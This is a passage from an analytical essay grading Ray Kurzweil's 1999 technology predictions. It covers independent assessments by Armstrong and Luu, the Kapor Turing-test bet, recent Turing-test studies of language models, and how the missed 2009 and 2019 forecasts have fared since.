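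The best remedy would have been to ask other people in 1999. One reader remembered marking which predictions in the book seemed right as a high school student, and hoped to find the copy. Those marks would give a rough baseline, although agreeing with a prediction is easier than thinking of it. Another reader suggested using a 1998 book of forecasts by Joseph McMoneagle, who claimed to see the future psychically, as a control group. McMoneagle made specific predictions, such as that the average computer in 2008 would have 128 megabytes of memory.

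Kurzweil's predictions also depend on one another, since faster chips help many of them come true and poor speech recognition makes many of them false. A commenter gave the extreme case of someone making a thousand predictions about computer speed in consecutive minutes. Almost all of them would be right or wrong together, so we would learn little more from the thousand results than from one.

According to a standard formula, n predictions that all have the same correlation r with each other carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Nobody has measured r for Kurzweil's book, but if it were only 0.1, the 172 statements would carry as much information as nine or ten independent predictions. This makes both the assessors' 42 percent and Kurzweil's 86 percent weak guides to how his next set of predictions will turn out. It does not narrow the gap between the two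 figures, since both describe the same events.

### Armstrong's verdict

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". In 2020, he introduced a grading of the same book's predictions for 2019 in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*. He described the 2009 results there as roughly evenly divided between right and wrong, which he thought was pretty good over ten years.

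The 2014 paper gives the fullest argument for both halves of this verdict. Kurzweil's book is one of its five case studies of famous predictions about artificial intelligence. Armstrong and colleagues call 42 percent impressive because many of the predictions were specific, and some, such as the one about idle computers and the human brain, failed for that reason. They also admit that it is very hard to judge in hindsight how difficult a prediction was, so "impressive" is an opinion here too.

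They then assess Kurzweil's model separately from his judgement. They reject the law of accelerating returns as a law of nature covering the evolution of life and all technology, because small accidents could have changed the whole timetable. The ancient Greeks might have started an industrial revolution, or a worse plague might have ruined Europe before the Renaissance. The law seems much more plausible to them when restricted to modern computing, since it is hard to imagine a technological society of the last fifty years in which computers did not improve exponentially. They take the 2009 results as support for this narrower version. The results do not justify that conclusion, because the assessors' total combines predictions about computing power with the many about how people would live and work.

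They argue that Kurzweil is not making good use of feedback, because he scored himself so far above independent assessors, and that readers should therefore trust his model more than his opinions. The paper says Kurzweil commissioned the grading, although he presents the October essay as his own review. Their argument is plausible but indirect. Kurzweil wrote the essay to answer critics, so it shows how he defends his predictions in public, and he may be harder on himself when he plans his own products.

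### Luu's comparison with other futurists

In 2022 Dan Luu graded Kurzweil alongside other futurists, which the volunteer gradings had not done, and gave him a far lower score than they did. He included the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists whose predictions were old enough and definite enough to check. For Kurzweil he used Wikipedia's summary of the predictions as it stood when Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, cited it in support of the 86 percent figure. Luu counted 4 of 59 predictions as correct, or 7 percent. Including a few he had left out as arguable would raise this to 7 of 62, or 11 percent.

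The 7 percent covers a list that runs from a voice-activated typewriter due in 1985 to the predictions for 2019, so it is not a score for 2009 alone. The list also condenses Kurzweil's text and leaves out modest sentences like the one about local roads. Luu graded more strictly than Armstrong's assessors. He gave no credit for near misses, required every part of a prediction to be true and set aside predictions he considered too vague to judge. He marked the prediction about cables wrong because cables were still everywhere in 2022. He also rejected the prediction about eyeglass displays, which did exist in 2009, because pilots were already using head-mounted displays when Kurzweil wrote. Armstrong's rule on triviality would have allowed that prediction.

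His figures for other people are therefore more informative than the 7 percent alone:

| Forecaster | Luu's score | What he graded |
|---|---|---|
| Michio Kaku, physicist | 3% | About half of a 1997 book |
| Ray Kurzweil | 7% | Wikipedia's list |
| Patrick Dixon, business author | 10% | A 1998 book |
| Steve Yegge, programmer | About 50% | Nine predictions from 2004 |

By this standard Kurzweil is an ordinary futurist. Yegge did much better, but Luu picked him from memory as someone with a good record and acknowledges that this introduces bias. Yegge was also writing about his own industry and mostly made predictions five to ten years ahead.

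Luu's table also does not account for how difficult the predictions were. The economist Bryan Caplan, another of Luu's cases, reports winning all 23 of his settled public bets, largely by waiting for other people to say something rash and betting against them. Kurzweil's defenders could argue that someone who predicts revolutions should not expect to match that record. Luu answers that Kurzweil's few successes on the list were mostly tame, such as continued economic growth and the wide use of cochlear implants, hearing devices that surgeons were already fitting in 1999. If Luu is right, the boldness of Kurzweil's predictions does not excuse his low score, because the bold ones mostly failed.

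## Were the missed predictions wrong or only early?

### The argument from lateness

Kurzweil bases his case for counting late predictions on a hypothetical outcome of his $20,000 bet with Mitch Kapor. He argues that if a computer passed the Turing test in 2033, four years too late for him to win, his vision of the future would still have been "essentially correct".

That may settle which of the two men was closer, but readers of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* mostly want to know what the world will be like in a given year. Plenty of people in 1999 believed that computers would someday translate speech and drive cars, and Kurzweil's predictions differed by including dates.

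Kurzweil also has more reason than most forecasters to care about dates, since he writes that the main use of his law in his own career "remains the timing of my specific technology projects". By that standard, an inventor fails by launching a product four years before its parts exist. John Rennie made this objection in IEEE Spectrum, writing that anyone who had followed Kurzweil's dates and built a business on self-driving cars or widespread speech translation "could be in trouble". Rennie still thought it fair to allow some latitude on dates.

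### Where the bet stands

The bet is still open. Under the terms of *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. Kurzweil is keeping to his forecast for about 2029, according to a September 2026 Hungarian news report, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*.

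Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, published the rules. Each man has a seat on a committee, or sends someone in his place, and the two choose a third member. The committee picks three human judges and three human "foils", who compete with the computer. Every judge exchanges text messages with each of the four candidates for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews. The computer must then pass two tests:

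- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two foils.

Even a computer that the judges couldn't tell from a human would often fail the ranking test. The judges' rankings would be random, so the computer would finish in the top two of four only about half the time, or slightly more often because ties count in its favour. A session has at least three of these trials, and the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. Kurzweil can call for an early session if he raises the money for it. The final session is due in 2029.

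Kurzweil has already passed up one easy chance to claim he was right. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the program lacking and posted a transcript. He expected a long period of dubious claims.

Recent results are much stronger. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat with a human and a machine at the same time for five minutes and then say which was the human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture well, interrogators picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. Without the persona, they picked it 36 percent of the time, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. *Modern AI is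 often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes a repeat of the experiment with 205 new participants and fifteen minutes per game. GPT-5 scored 59 percent, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, scored 17 percent.

These tests were easier for the machine than the one in the bet:

| | Jones and Bergen | Kapor bet |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 or 15 minutes for two simultaneous chats | 2 hours with each candidate |
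| Judges | Students and paid online participants | Three people whom the committee selects |
| Human competitors | One | Three |
| Standard for passing | Judges pick the machine about as often as the human | The machine fools two of three judges and ranks level with or above two of the humans |

It is unclear how much the extra time would help the judges. GPT-5 scored lower over fifteen minutes than GPT-4.5 did over five, but these were different models. Meta's LLaMa-3.1, given a persona, scored 56 percent in both experiments. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) examined 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games and found that human judges did not simply get better as conversations got longer, although few of the conversations were very long. A two-hour conversation with a judge who is trying to expose a machine is still a different kind of test.

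Hager and colleagues found that GPTZero, a commercial detector, identified the human conversation in 89 percent of the pairs, compared with 55 percent for the original human judges. A judge in the Kapor bet probably could not use such a tool, because the rules require human judges without machine-enhanced intelligence and give the use of an external computer as an example of enhancement.

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus expect Kurzweil to win the bet. On a question posted by Barnett (2020), by October 2025 they gave a computer an 85 percent chance of passing the Turing test before 2030. On a similar question about a long, adversarial Turing test, their central estimate was May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. The prediction Kurzweil used to illustrate his argument about lateness may therefore come true on time.

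Passing the Turing test may prove less than Kurzweil expected. His rules treat a pass as a demonstration of human-level intelligence, but Benjamin Bergen, one of the two researchers, told UC San Diego that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", since the models won by making mistakes as a person would. Researchers largely gave up the test as a formal benchmark years ago, according to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), an article from CHIA, a University of Cambridge AI centre.

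### What became of the 2009 misses

Several of the predictions that had not come true by 2009 have had time to do so since:

| Prediction for 2009 | Later outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A 20-petaflop supercomputer | IBM's Sequoia had a theoretical peak of 20 petaflops in 2012; China's Tianhe-2 sustained 33.9 in 2013 | 3–4 years |
| A trillion-dollar company west of the Mississippi and north of the Mason-Dixon Line | Amazon briefly in September 2018, Microsoft in April 2019 | 9–10 years |
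| Translating telephones in common use | Samsung added live call translation to its phones in January 2024, Apple in September 2025 | About 15 years |
| Most text comes from dictation | Most people still type | 17 years so far |
| Intelligent roads for long journeys | Cars drive themselves on ordinary streets | No sign of them |

The supercomputer prediction is Kurzweil's best case for having been only early. A critic had called it "wildly, laughably wrong", and in raw speed it was, since the machine Kurzweil cited was about 18 times too slow. Eighteen is a little more than four doublings, so if speeds double every year, the delay is about four years. In general, if speeds double every d years, a shortfall by a factor of k means a delay of d × log₂ k years. "Only early" has a definite meaning for predictions like this one, because the curve gives a new date that anyone can check.

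Most of the other misses have no such curve. Microsoft, the company Kurzweil had in mind, did reach a trillion-dollar valuation, but about ten years late, which is still wrong by his own rule. Apple reached that value first, in August 2018, but its headquarters are too far south to fit the prediction.

Kurzweil graded his prediction of translating telephones "essentially correct", in effect forecasting that they would be common within a few years, and thought they were likely to become quite popular in 2010. The apps he cited did exist, but the pseudonymous writer Gwern, looking back in 2020, thought people had started using machine translation in ordinary conversation only within the last few years. Translation of phone calls, which is closer to what the book describes, came even later. The technology was at an early stage in 2009, but Kurzweil's revised date was also wrong.

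Dictation is a different case, because there is little reason to think this prediction was merely early. In 2010 Kurzweil thought dictation might become the main way of writing within ten years. The technology he was waiting for has arrived, and phones now transcribe speech well and for free, but most people still type. Typing is quiet and private and makes it easy to fix a half-formed sentence, and better speech recognition does not change those advantages.

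Kurzweil also said intelligent roads were about ten years away, and the timing was good if he meant self-driving cars in general. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless ride service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. But Kurzweil had predicted sensors in long-distance highways, with local roads still mostly conventional.

Driverless cars in late 2026 are almost the opposite of what Kurzweil predicted. They carry their own cameras, radar and laser scanners and work mainly on city streets. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways, where he had expected automatic driving.

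Kurzweil was right that cars would drive themselves, but wrong about where they would do so and what would make it possible. An investor who acted on his book's forecast would have put money into highway sensors, and waiting longer would not have made that investment succeed.

### The predictions for 2019

The book's predictions for 2019 are a larger test of whether Kurzweil does better with more time. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong divided them into 105 statements and again asked for volunteers to grade them. Of the 46 volunteers with valid email addresses, 34 returned grades, and 24 of those graded every statement. The 34 made 3,078 assessments, or about 29 per statement. The first volunteer grading had about three per statement, so the verdicts on individual statements are much more reliable this time.

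Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the shares, which are clearly worse than those of the nine assessors for 2009:

| Verdict | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 16% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

The 2019 column adds up to 101 because of rounding. A LessWrong reader put the share of plain "false" verdicts at 50 percent, but Armstrong wrote that more than half were strongly wrong, which fits 52 percent better.

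Part of the decline may come from a change in the instructions. The first assessors allowed Kurzweil two extra years, whereas the second group had to judge whether a statement was true in 2019 and ignore the effects of COVID-19. A reader pointed out that two false predictions, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, became true in 2020. This happened because of the pandemic, and another reader objected that Kurzweil had described remote teaching as the norm. Most of the failed statements would still have been false two years later.

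The assessors agreed with one another moderately well. Armstrong scored the five verdicts from 1 for "true" to 5 for "false" and calculated the standard deviation of each statement's scores. The average was 0.97, where 0 means that everyone agreed, 1.4 means an even spread over all five verdicts, and 2 means that half chose "true" and half "false". Assessors disagreed most, at 1.7, about the claim that computation is so widespread that a student's lack of a computer is "rarely an issue".

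Every assessor called the same five statements false, and all five concern virtual reality or something close to it. Kurzweil predicted that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eye, and that people could be fooled about whether someone was physically present. He also predicted that a fully convincing "all-enveloping tactile environment" would be widely available. People would use it for medical examinations and for sex, and would often prefer it even with a human partner nearby. The five failures are related, because people could not use or prefer a tactile environment that did not exist.

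The statement with the best average score, 1.3, was that the human underclass "continues as an issue". The next, at 1.4, was that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded practically every move they made. Armstrong defends both, saying that many people in 1999 expected utopian changes and that the privacy prediction was truly non-trivial. His case is stronger for the databases than for the encryption, since the public had been able to use the strong encryption program PGP since 1991. In both statements, Kurzweil also predicted that an existing problem would continue, which is usually safer than predicting a new machine.

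### Ten years late, half speed or no pattern

While discussing these results, LessWrong readers considered two ways in which Kurzweil might be consistently early. He might be right about everything but ten years ahead of events, an idea from a forum thread called "Kurzweil's 2009 is our 2019". Or progress might run at half the speed he expects, so that changes he predicted in 1999 for ten years ahead take twenty. Both make the same prediction about his 2009 list, and they separate only afterwards:

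| Kurzweil's date | If he is ten years early | If progress runs at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2019 | 2019 |
| 2019 | 2029 | 2039 |
| 2029 | 2039 | 2059 |

One reader gave the first idea a 15 percent chance of being right and the second 25 percent. Armstrong expected neither and thought that some predictions were right, some premature and some wrong. He still suggested grading the 2019 list again in 2029 and 2039. He noted that most of Kurzweil's predictions stay true once they become true, so the score should rise anyway as technology advances. To show that Kurzweil had been ten years early, the statements would therefore have to come true nearly all together, and a somewhat better score in 2029 would not be enough.

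Another reader used principal component analysis to look for a few underlying factors that could explain the differences among the verdicts. The strongest factor explained only 14 percent of the variation, and the next three explained 11, 9 and 8 percent. This loosely fits Armstrong's view, but the analysis concerned how people judged the statements in 2019, so it doesn't test when the statements will come true.

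The dates collected since then support Armstrong. If either theory of delay were right, the 2009 misses should have come true around 2019. The trillion-dollar company appeared at almost exactly that time, but the supercomputer arrived seven years too early, and the predictions about dictation and intelligent roads have still not come true. The Turing test fits even worse. Under the theories, machines would pass it in 2039 or 2059, but language models were already passing short versions by 2025.

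Gwern more usefully divided the predictions by subject. He thought Kurzweil had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but had done much better on software. Speech recognition, live captions in glasses and translation apps had all become real by 2020, and Gwern doubted that anyone could have predicted them in 1999 by extrapolating from the methods of the time. People would also have dismissed the claim that "massively parallel neural nets" would be in wide use.

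This pattern has held since 2020. Neural networks now run translation, dictation and chatbots, but the genetic algorithms that Kurzweil named alongside them never became as important. Chips are still made of silicon, not the carbon nanotubes he predicted. Data centres still store much of their data on spinning disks, which he expected to disappear by 2019. He also predicted a life expectancy of over 100, but in the United States it was about 79 in 2019 and has hardly risen since.

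Kurzweil was also early on the price of computing, where his law of accelerating returns should have done best. The book's timeline for 2019 includes a device costing $1,000 in 1999 dollars, or about $2,000 today, with roughly the computing power of the human brain, which he put at 20 quadrillion calculations per second. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2025 for $1,999, performs about 105 trillion 32-bit calculations per second, or roughly one 190th of the target. With its lowest-precision arithmetic, it reaches about 3.4 quadrillion, or one sixth. By the formula used for the supercomputer, the card was between two and a half and seven and a half doublings short, six years after Kurzweil's date.
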